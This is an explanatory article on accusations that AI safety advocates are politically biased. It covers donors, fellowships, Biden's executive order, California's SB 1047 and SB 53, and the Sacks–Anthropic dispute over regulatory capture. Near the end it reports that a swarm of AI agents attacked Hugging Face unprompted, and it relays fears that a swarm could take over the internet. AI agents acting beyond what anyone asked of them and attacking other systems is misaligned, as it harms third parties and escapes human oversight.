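# Political bias accusations against AI safety advocates, and the claim that one side's politics were tolerated while it was ahead

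## What does it mean to say that AI safety is politically biased?

AI safety advocates are people and groups trying to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence through research, campaigning or proposing laws. Some work at AI companies, but many do not. Few outsiders paid attention to them until OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Their concerns had reached the White House by October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI.

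Critics in Silicon Valley and Washington describe AI safety advocates as a partisan, mostly left-leaning network. The advocates reply that the critics are the partisan ones, backed by industry money and government power. Some critics also make the narrower charge that safety advocates accepted one side's politics while that side led in government or in the technology, and objected only when the other side rose. People on both sides use "safety" and "bias" in several senses, often within the same speech, so those senses need to be distinguished first.

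### What safety advocates want

Most of the advocates' proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. Advocates want developers to test these models for dangerous abilities before release and to disclose their safety plans and any serious accidents. Many also want limits on the pace of development, though they disagree about how strict the limits should be. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, responded in *TIME* that a pause was too little and the work should stop. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* contrasts Yudkowsky's followers with a milder wing, which hopes that a cautious company at the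 frontier, usually Anthropic, can raise its competitors' standards.

Human extinction is the best-known worry of AI safety advocates, but they have many others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) surveys the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts. It covers deliberate misuse of AI, malfunctions, and systemic risks, according to ASIS International's summary.

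A separate field, usually called AI ethics or fairness, studies harm that AI systems already do to particular groups, such as face recognition that works less well for some races. Work on misinformation deals with false claims and how they spread. Content moderation means deciding which posts a platform removes or which requests a chatbot refuses. Frontier safety is distinct from all three. For example, a company can test whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon without taking a view on what the model should say about immigration.

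In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) call the picture of two hostile camps a caricature but find real differences between safety and ethics researchers. The deepest is over how likely it is that developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control. Safety researchers generally expect this, while ethics researchers think it negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. Safety researchers also tend to count everyone's interests, including those of future generations, whereas ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry most of the burdens. Yet both groups doubt that companies take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same rules. Bristow and colleagues also explain why the word "safety" causes resentment. If it refers only to extinction, a discriminatory policing tool doesn't count as a safety problem, even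 for the people it misjudges.

Critics often treat all of these concerns as one. In July 2024, before the Senate Commerce Committee voted on a bill to establish the government's AI Safety Institute in law (IT Brew, 2024), Republican Senator Ted Cruz of Texas mocked a new bureaucracy that would stop AI from spreading disinformation, promoting bias, accelerating climate change and annihilating the human race (Senate Commerce Committee, *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*). In a later inquiry, he called a privacy group's work on the equitable use of AI an AI "safety" agenda (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*).

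The British government treated bias as part of AI safety before Cruz did. When it founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gave it a remit running from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, as The Independent recalled. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, in a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), ministers said the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", which is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description. The statement also assigned work on discrimination to other programmes. Governments can therefore separate the two subjects, as Britain's now has, but the institute's original remit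 encouraged critics to confuse them.

### The factions in American AI politics

The quarrel has more than two sides. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, sorts the people who shape US policy on AI into six groups:

- The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials in or near Silicon Valley who ally with the Republican Party and oppose most regulation of AI, among them the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, formerly President Donald Trump's "AI czar".
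- AI safety advocates think advanced AI could be catastrophic and want binding rules for frontier companies, with both parties behind them.
- The AI ethics camp puts discrimination and other present harms first.
- AI populists, who come from the progressive movement, object less to the technology than to the people who control it.
- MAGA populists, the part of Trump's base around figures such as his former adviser Steve Bannon, distrust large technology companies and worry about jobs, children and religious life.
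- Pragmatists work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

Gage takes part in the politics the guide describes. Gage directs the Higher Ground Institute, which helps progressive organisations adopt new technology and whose founders wanted a hub for "the Democratic and progressive space", according to Higher Ground Labs' *Beyond Better Tools*. Justen, whose guide describes similar divisions, also discloses an interest, since his employer takes money from a large funder of AI safety. Still, *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, in The American Conservative, describes much the same split on the right, with populist and religious skeptics opposing techno-optimists and most elected Republicans somewhere in between. The split is probably real, since observers with such different loyalties agree on it.

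Democrats are also divided. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that New York's governor and a progressive state senator disagreed over how far to extend a pause on new data centres. Axios also described Humans First, a group that protests against data centres and is led by a veteran of the conservative Tea Party movement. The group now faces accusations of being a front for the left, despite its organisers' record of loyalty to Trump.

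Factions can also be identified by what they mean by "safety." According to Gage's *The AI Factions* (September 2026 edition), safety advocates mean extinction risk, the ethics camp means discrimination, MAGA populists mean child protection, and the tech right sees the word as a disguise for self-serving regulation.

Much of the argument about affiliation concerns effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. It began with evidence-based giving to people in extreme poverty. Justen writes that by 2019 its leading thinkers ranked rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the coming century. Its biggest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and has put more than $530 million into reducing risks from advanced AI. Justen, who knows these circles well, warns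 that people's affiliations are a poor guide to their exact beliefs.

Preemption means that a federal law or order overrides or blocks state laws. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. A statute can displace state law explicitly or by implication, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023). The tech right wants one national rule for AI instead of many state ones. According to Stateside's *Federal AI Preemption vs. State Reality* (2026), the White House asked Congress for this in March 2026, in a plan that also aimed to prevent censorship. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Individuals, companies and unions may all fund one, according to the FEC's *Types of nonconnected PACs*, and both sides of the AI dispute have funded them.

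### Three senses of bias

A critic who calls AI safety politically biased may be talking about people, about rules or about machines.

Affiliation bias concerns people's party, donations, employers and funders. If eleven of the twelve staff at a research institute had given money to Democratic candidates, donation records would be enough to prove that the institute leans Democratic.

Policy bias means that a proposed rule serves one party or company more than the public. Suppose the largest AI developer's lobbyists write a clause into a bill that requires every developer to buy a $30 million audit each year. The largest developer can easily afford the audit, but its smaller rivals close. People call this regulatory capture, meaning that regulation serves the companies it regulates, but the scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define the term more strictly. Their definition, which The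 New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes, requires that regulation consistently or repeatedly turn from the public interest towards the industry's, and that the industry cause this through its own intent and action. They note that most people who allege capture never try to show that the industry caused it. Carpenter concedes in ProMarket that the public interest is hard to define, and suggests looking for it in the laws that Congress has passed. By this standard, a large company's support for a bill is a reason to suspect capture but does little to prove it.

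Output bias is a political slant in an AI model's answers. For example, a chatbot might write an essay for higher taxes but refuse to write one against them. An investigator could detect this by comparing the model's answers to pairs of requests that differ only in their political direction.

Evidence for one of these senses is not evidence for another. The eleven donors might draft a bill that treats every company fairly, and a staff drawn equally from both parties might have drafted the audit bill. The chatbot may have picked up its slant from its training text, or from the people its maker hired to grade answers, without any safety advocate being involved. An accuser who infers one sense from another needs evidence connecting the two, such as a draft showing that party loyalty shaped a clause, or a safety test that rewarded left-leaning answers. Affiliation is a good reason to look for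 that evidence. Defenders need it too, since a bipartisan list of donors does not make a bill fair.

### Whether motive matters

The warnings could be true even if the critics proved affiliation bias. Whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen depends on the model and the novice, not on how the tester votes. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Bristow and colleagues report that some researchers, inside and outside the field, make a version of this argument. They hold that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever one thinks of the other opinions of the people who developed the idea.

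In his July 2024 speech, Cruz questioned both AI companies' motives and the danger itself. He said that the companies play up the danger to win rules that keep out competitors. He also said that the existential dangers are theoretical and that nobody has seen such damage, a claim one can examine without knowing the companies' intentions.

But most people cannot examine the evidence themselves, because they have no laboratory and no access to unreleased models. They have to decide whom to believe, and motive is relevant to that decision. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a September 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, urged readers to identify the ideologies behind AI warnings for roughly this reason.

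Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much an expert's motives should affect the weight given to a warning. Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real, and an expert would warn of it 90 per cent of the time if it were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. After hearing the warning, the listener should raise the estimate to 50 per cent. If the expert has a funder who likes warnings, and so would issue one 80 per cent of the time even with no danger, the estimate should rise only to about 11 per cent. If the expert would give the warning whatever the facts, it should stay at 10 per cent. Critics overreach when they lower the estimate further, because a biased warning may be worthless as evidence of danger but is not evidence of safety. Likewise, an investor's claim that AI is harmless is not evidence of safety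 if the investor would make it whatever the facts.

The calculation also explains why a warning from an unexpected source carries more weight. Bristow and colleagues call people who break with their own side in this way "surprising validators." Bannon became one in October 2025, when, as the NonZero Newsletter noted, he joined well-known AI scientists in signing a statement against building superintelligence without confidence that it will be safe. His signature is little evidence on the technical question, since he has no special knowledge of it, but it makes the warning harder to explain by party loyalty alone.

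### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. | The American Conservative |
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter asking for a six-month pause. | Bristow and colleagues |
| May 2023 | AI scientists and company heads sign a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to nuclear war. | NonZero Newsletter |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI. | IT Brew |
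| 31 July 2024 | The Senate Commerce Committee passes a bill to establish the US AI Safety Institute in law. | IT Brew |
| 14 February 2025 | Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. | UK government |
| July 2025 | The Senate votes 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. | Gage |
| October 2025 | Public figures including Steve Bannon sign a statement against unsafe superintelligence. | NonZero Newsletter |
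| December 2025 | President Trump signs an order creating a task force to sue states over their AI laws. | Justen |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. | Stateside |
| November 2026 | Democrats flip more than 40 House seats in the midterm elections; in an exit poll, 56% of voters call AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. | Gage |

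## How did AI safety become linked to the Democratic Party?

In 2022 AI safety was not clearly associated with either American party, and few politicians had heard of it. By February 2025 a Republican president had repealed the main federal policy on AI safety, and his vice-president was telling foreign leaders that he would rather not talk about it.

### Bankman-Fried's donations

AI safety's first big patron in electoral politics was Sam Bankman-Fried, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a believer in effective altruism. WGLT (2022) reported that he was drawn to "impressive people" working on AI and pandemics. One of them was Carrick Flynn, an AI policy researcher who ran in a Democratic primary for a U.S. House seat in Oregon in May 2022. Bankman-Fried's super PAC, Protect Our Future, spent $11.4 million on Flynn, according to Willamette Week (2022). It also funded the $846,000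 that another super PAC spent on him. Flynn lost by two to one.

Bankman-Fried was the second-biggest Democratic-leaning donor of the 2022 elections, according to figures from the tracking group OpenSecrets cited by Courthouse News. His donations to Republicans were less visible. Ryan Salame, another FTX executive, gave more than $20 million to Republican campaigns in his own name. Quartz reported that after FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried said he had given roughly equal amounts to both parties, but that "all my Republican donations were dark" because he expected the press to react badly.

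His word alone is weak evidence, but prosecutors described a similar scheme. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Former FTX Executive Ryan Salame Sentenced To 90 Months In Prison*, counted more than 300 unlawful contributions, made through straw donors or with company funds. They were meant to raise Bankman-Fried's standing in Washington and win over candidates who could help pass laws that suited FTX or his personal agenda. In a sentencing memo, the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) put the illegal total above $100 million. According to the indictment, as reported by Schwartz (2023) in *Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX straw donors made tens of millions of dollars*, a political consultant told one executive that he would be "the center-left face of our spending" and would have to give to progressive causes "for transactional purposes". A different executive aligned himself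 publicly with conservatives and gave to Republicans at Bankman-Fried's direction.

Most of this money is therefore poor evidence that AI safety was a Democratic project. It went to both parties, and much of it served a crypto business. The Oregon race is better evidence, because a donor who worried about AI spent heavily there to get an AI specialist elected to Congress as a Democrat. That spending was also the part that reporters could see at the time.

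Bankman-Fried also funded AI safety itself. Fortune (2022) reported that he led a $580 million investment round in Anthropic and that his FTX Future Fund had pledged $160 million to causes that included a lot of AI safety research. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI safety came to public notice just as its best-known donor was about to be charged with fraud.

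The general public hardly connected effective altruism with FTX. According to *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a 2023 collection of surveys, about 99 per cent of Americans who had heard of effective altruism did not mention FTX. The damage was greater inside the movement. Members' satisfaction fell by between half a point and a point on a ten-point scale, and over 30 per cent said they had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures. New sign-ups to the movement's main giving pledge dropped by about 70 per cent in 2023. The collection also mentions anecdotal reports that people working in policy were unusually spooked, and describes this as plausible but unmeasured.

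### The fellows in Washington

After FTX collapsed, the field relied more on Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and in October 2023 reporters began to look at how that money reached Washington. Politico found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that each of the three senators helping Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer lead Congress's inquiry into AI rules (Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young) had a fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat with a plan to license AI developers, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

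The money passed through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that ran the fellowship. This was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people working in Congress or the executive branch. Open Philanthropy had earlier run a similar programme under its own name, and its grant page for 2022 lists 15 fellows and their hosts. The total was $2,869,940, or about $190,000 per fellow, including running costs and grants to some of the hosts. Ten of the fellows went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to federal departments or agencies, and two to the Senate. Lazzaro called the operation covert. That is a strong word for the 2022 group, at least, because Open Philanthropy listed those fellows on its website, though a voter dealing with one of these offices would have had no reason to know who paid the adviser.

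Horizon replied that its fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Open Philanthropy's spokesman also pointed to Horizon's independence. But even without screening applicants for ideology, a programme can fill offices with people who share its funder's worries, if those are the people who apply.

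The critics of 2023 complained that talk of long-term dangers would distract Congress from rules that would bind technology companies now, and that the AI industry was placing its own people where they could write the law. They were not accusing anyone of helping the Democrats, and two of the four senators whose offices Lazzaro listed were Republicans. But the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, retold Politico's story as one about a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation. Critics could use the same facts to complain about corporate influence or about the left, and the second complaint was more useful to Republicans.

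Later that month, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several new AI policy groups, most of them linked to effective altruism. Their funding came from different sources. Eric Gastfriend, co-founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said he was paying for it himself, while the AI Policy Institute relied on anonymous donors from technology and finance. The institute's head, Daniel Colson, was trying to distance himself from effective altruism after the Bankman-Fried affair, although he had once co-directed a project to start effective altruism student groups at every college. Matsakis placed such groups in one "broad ideological tradition". That seems fair, and it made them easy to attack together.

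### Biden's executive order

Biden signed his executive order on AI ten days after Matsakis's article. Its main safety measure was a reporting rule for "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously help someone make weapons of mass destruction, mount cyberattacks or let a system evade human control. Developers had to share safety test results with the government under the Defense Production Act, as Defense One (2024) summarised it. Nobody can be sure how dangerous a model will be before training it, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department could define something better. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) sets out what triggered a report:

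- a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations;
- a model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general limit;
- a computing cluster in one data centre, with fast internal connections, able in theory to perform 10^20 operations per second.

A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or a little under 12 days, to reach the general limit for a model. Very few companies could afford such a training run. The rule was also mild, because a company could report an alarming test result and still release the model.

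The same document also set out civil rights policy. Biden wrote that AI policy must be consistent with his administration's "dedication to advancing equity and civil rights". In the seventh section, which was devoted to that goal, he directed the Attorney General to report on AI in sentencing, bail and policing, the Labor Department to publish guidance on discrimination in hiring by federal contractors, and housing officials to address tenant screening. Elsewhere he asked for "equity principles" in health care AI.

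In the order's text, these instructions are nearly separate from the reporting rule. The seventh section is addressed to government agencies and does not depend on the limits on training runs. The two subjects overlap in one definition, that of "red-teaming", which is adversarial testing that looks for a model's flaws. The order lists "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among those flaws. An opponent who suspected that safety testing would turn into testing for progressive opinions could quote at least that phrase. By July 2024, according to Defense One, the order had also produced a final rule on nondiscrimination for AI in health programmes.

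Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in Trump's White House, made a careful version of this complaint just after the 2024 election, in Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*. He borrowed the columnist Ezra Klein's phrase "everything-bagel" liberalism, which describes the habit of adding many other policy goals to every policy. His main example was a voluntary guide to AI risk from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It recommends that companies that only use AI consult environmental groups, among many others, about trade-offs involving equity and the planet. Drafters of state bills then cited the guide, sometimes as a minimum standard. Ball wrote that many Republicans had come to see AI safety as a progressive cultural cause or as another attempt at censorship by big technology companies, and that they were "not wholly wrong".

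Ball was criticizing the administration more than the safety advocates, and the order supports his choice of target. It traces its equity policy to the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and to a February 2023 order on racial equity, both of which predate the open letter asking for a pause. The equity policy was part of the agenda of the AI ethics camp and the Biden White House, but the same order also included the reporting rule that safety advocates wanted.

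The shifting meaning of "AI safety" made matters worse. Researchers had first used the term for the fear that a system would pursue its own hostile aims. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (June 2024) describes how people stretched it to cover biased algorithms and then chatbot "guardrails". After Google's image generator drew some of America's founders as Black, many on the right took guardrails as proof that the companies' AI was "woke". Elon Musk, who had long worried about dangerous AI, was by then using "safety" to mean an AI that tells the truth even when it is politically incorrect.

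### California's SB 1047

The biggest fight over an AI safety law in 2024 did not follow party lines. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 that February. The bill would have required developers to write and follow safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have let the state's attorney general sue over catastrophic harm.

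Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, gives an account from inside the campaign on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The bill had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety and Encode Justice, a youth group, backed it because of the risks from AI. Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit, wanted a public computing cluster so that academics could train models without asking investors for money. Someone struck a deal to put both aims into one bill, a small-scale example of the bundling Ball disliked.

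Supporters of the bill argued that some dangers can only be prevented by regulating the companies that build AI. A rule for users, they said, would not stop terrorists from adapting a company's model to make a biological weapon, because terrorists would ignore California regulations. Opponents said the bill would crush innovation and could apply to small developers. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, wrote that the bill's "kill switch" would destroy the open-source community, whose members publish models for anyone to run and change. An article that Alexander quotes calls this false and points out that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned loudly against the bill, had invested in Li's start-up.

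Some venture capital firms spread the claim that the bill would send start-up founders to jail. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, called this a misrepresentation. Earlier versions would have required developers to certify facts to the state under penalty of perjury, so a founder could in principle have been prosecuted for lying. The bill never made it a crime to build a model that went wrong, and Wiener removed the perjury provision in August.

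Opponents also called the bill regulatory capture by the largest AI companies. This is hard to believe, since three of the biggest developers, OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed it. There is slight evidence for the charge in that Anthropic came to support the bill after Wiener adopted its suggestions.

The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. After each side accused the other of slanted polling, people from both camps agreed on neutral wording for a poll, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25, with strong support from voters of both parties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered only the most expensive models and might give the public "a false sense of security". Alexander answers that nobody in the fight had wanted stricter rules for small models. He suspects, without offering direct evidence,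 that Newsom was repaying the investor Ron Conway, an ally and donor who had lobbied against the bill.

Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, and Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor, also opposed the bill. Musk, who had endorsed Trump in July, supported it. A Democratic governor would have had trouble blocking AI safety's most important bill if AI safety had already been fully a Democratic cause.

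The veto nevertheless pushed some advocates to the left. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host close to effective altruism, asked publicly whether they should now join unions and campaigners on misinformation and AI ethics in backing one broad bill. Ball replied that the movement could easily become "just another generic left-wing cause", and that this might work, but he hoped it would not try. Alexander was more tempted. He had assumed that the left would never accept people like him as allies, and was surprised that the socialist magazine *Jacobin* treated the dispute as "capitalism versus humanity". He wrote that socialists had long accused safety advocates of helping technology companies to advertise, and that the campaign had shown them that this was wrong.

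### The Republican platform and the repeal

Republicans settled their position while Californians argued. Soon after Biden issued his order, Trump began signalling that he would scrap it, Fortune (2024) reported. In December 2023, according to TIME, Ben Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's partner in Andreessen Horowitz, attacked efforts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D" (FLOPs are the arithmetic operations counted under the order). He also promised that the firm would support like-minded candidates and oppose those who wanted to "kill America's advanced technological future". In June 2024 Trump held a fundraiser in San Francisco with technology executives and venture capitalists, which Tech Oversight's *Project 2025 and RNC platform* (2024) connects with the party's softer line on the industry. Trump said "tech guys" in California had given him $12 million.

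On 8 July the Republican Party (2024) adopted a platform with two sentences on AI. In the first, the party promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, which it said hinders innovation and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". In the second, it offered "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. These sentences directly follow a promise to end the Democrats' "crackdown" on cryptocurrency, in a chapter that opens with a pledge to slash regulation. Andreessen and Horowitz announced their support for Trump about a week later, citing Biden's policies on crypto and AI among their reasons.

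Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told TIME that safety was a bipartisan issue. Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order in the White House, said it should concern every American if the Trump campaign considered national security safeguards "radical liberal ideas". But the platform's drafters had rejected the whole order, including the reporting rule, without distinguishing the safeguards from the rest.

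Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Within days he issued a second order directing his advisers, including the new special adviser for AI and crypto, to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). In February Vice-President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He also warned that when large incumbents ask for safety rules, governments should check whom the rules would benefit, and he promised that American AI would stay free of ideological bias.

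### Did the advocates bring it on themselves?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, blames Biden's use of an executive order. The order "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed a bipartisan effort in Congress that had been gaining momentum, he said in the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*. Some safety advocates agree and also blame themselves. They say advocates took technocratic proposals to whoever held power, which happened to be a Democratic administration, and never insisted on Republican co-sponsors, which an executive order cannot have. They also think the order wasn't worth it, because its reporting rule would have reduced the danger only slightly without further laws, and going around Congress made those laws harder to pass.

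Other advocates reply that Congress was not going to act soon anyway, and that the order made testing a normal subject for companies and officials. They attribute the Republican reaction to a general dislike of regulation and a wish to undo whatever Biden had done. Horowitz's statement is good evidence for the first motive. In December 2023 he was complaining about limits on computing power, which were the safety part of the order, so removing the language about equity would not have satisfied him. SB 1047 is further evidence, since investors fought it just as hard even though it had no equity section and Biden had nothing to do with it.

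But that comparison also suggests that a partisan split was not inevitable. In California, the same investors made similar arguments about innovation, and the result was a quarrel among Democrats. In Washington, they could attack an order signed by a Democratic president and quote its long section on civil rights, and the quarrel became one between the parties. The industry would probably have objected whatever the advocates did, but opponents needed something like the Biden order to make the "Radical Leftwing" label plausible.

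Ordinary Republicans had not called for a partisan fight over AI safety either. In a June 2024 poll reported by TIME, 75 per cent of Republicans and the same share of Democrats preferred a careful approach to AI over racing to be first. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, ran the poll, so the exact figure is somewhat doubtful. Advocates who met Republican congressional staff in 2025 found them less hostile than expected and mostly waiting to learn the new administration's position.

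In 2026 Trump signed his own order on advanced AI, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of its tasks resemble those in the order he had revoked. Trump's version relies on voluntary oversight and avoids licensing, so Republicans still disliked regulation. But the 2024 platform is hard to explain as a considered rejection of federal attention to dangerous models when the same president returned to the subject within eighteen months.

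## What do the critics accuse AI safety advocates of?

Until 2025, critics mainly objected to what the Biden administration had done in the name of AI safety. After Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, they turned to the people who had wanted it. They say that Anthropic spreads fear to win rules that suit it, that a few wealthy donors fund groups that look independent of one another, that effective altruism is a creed most Americans would reject, and that "safety" is online censorship under another name. Critics often make these accusations together, but some have much more evidence behind them than others.

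### Regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the technology his company was building. Sacks, then the White House AI czar, replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

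The dispute seems to have grown out of SB 53, which Governor Newsom had signed at the end of September. The law, a milder successor to SB 1047, requires large developers to publish information about their safety practices and protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support the bill. After it passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it".

Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed a state law only because Congress had not acted. It would prefer a single federal standard and had proposed one. He also argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, was not persuaded. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Krishnan accused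 safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. The accusation has some merit, because a company that has to publish a safety plan for California in effect publishes it for everyone.

Reid Hoffman, a Democratic donor who had opposed SB 1047, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". But his venture capital firm has invested in Anthropic, so his praise is weak evidence. Sacks answered by calling Hoffman a leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", which had no bearing on whether SB 53 hurts start-ups. Amodei then published a statement correcting what he called inaccurate claims about Anthropic's policies, and said he strongly agreed with Vance's recent comments on AI. Nolan points out that Amodei had earlier likened Trump to a "feudal warlord". His company had also opposed the administration over preemption, and he had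 criticised its handling of chip exports to China. Sacks denied targeting Anthropic and noted that the White House had just approved the company's chatbot, Claude, for government use.

The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks left his White House post. The investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). Sacks replied that Amodei himself had not addressed the remark. Baker's account is second-hand and his sources are unnamed, so it does not establish whether Amodei said it.

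Sacks also said that a federal regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and that new models would wait for approval while Chinese developers carried on. He wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, whereas Sacks and his allies think it "too powerful to centralize".

Amodei answered that whether regulation favours large companies depends on what is in it. He said Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but he attributed this to the cost of the large amount of computing needed to train and run powerful models, and said it was far from leaving only one surviving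 company.

Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires both that rules repeatedly favour an industry over the public and that the industry brought this about. Sacks has good evidence of Anthropic's efforts, since the company openly backed SB 53. He has much less evidence of damage to start-ups, because the law's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If those duties cost $5 million a year, they would take a quarter of the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million, but that start-up is exempt. Anthropic, whose revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026, would pay less than a hundredth of one per cent, while a company that had only just crossed the threshold would pay about 1 per cent. The law might therefore give Anthropic a small advantage over mid-sized challengers, but Sacks was worried about start-ups.

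Anthropic could also gain from a law that requires what it already does. It had been publishing safety policies since 2023, so complying with SB 53 probably cost it less than it cost a rival of the same size that had not published any.

Sacks's argument about approval queues is stronger than his argument about regulatory capture. If a regulator had to approve every new model, releases would slow down regardless of Anthropic's motives. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that some of China's AI rules are stricter than America's. The restaurants show that competition can survive regulation, but a health inspector does not have to approve each new dish before a restaurant serves it. SB 53 does not require approval for new models either, so Sacks's objection applies to later, stricter proposals.

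### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI before spending four months at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he was worried about unsafe development and thought people underestimated what AI could do. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". By the next day the post had more than 115 million views. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

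On 12 September Amodei published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, so progress had sped up sharply since the summer. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

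- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

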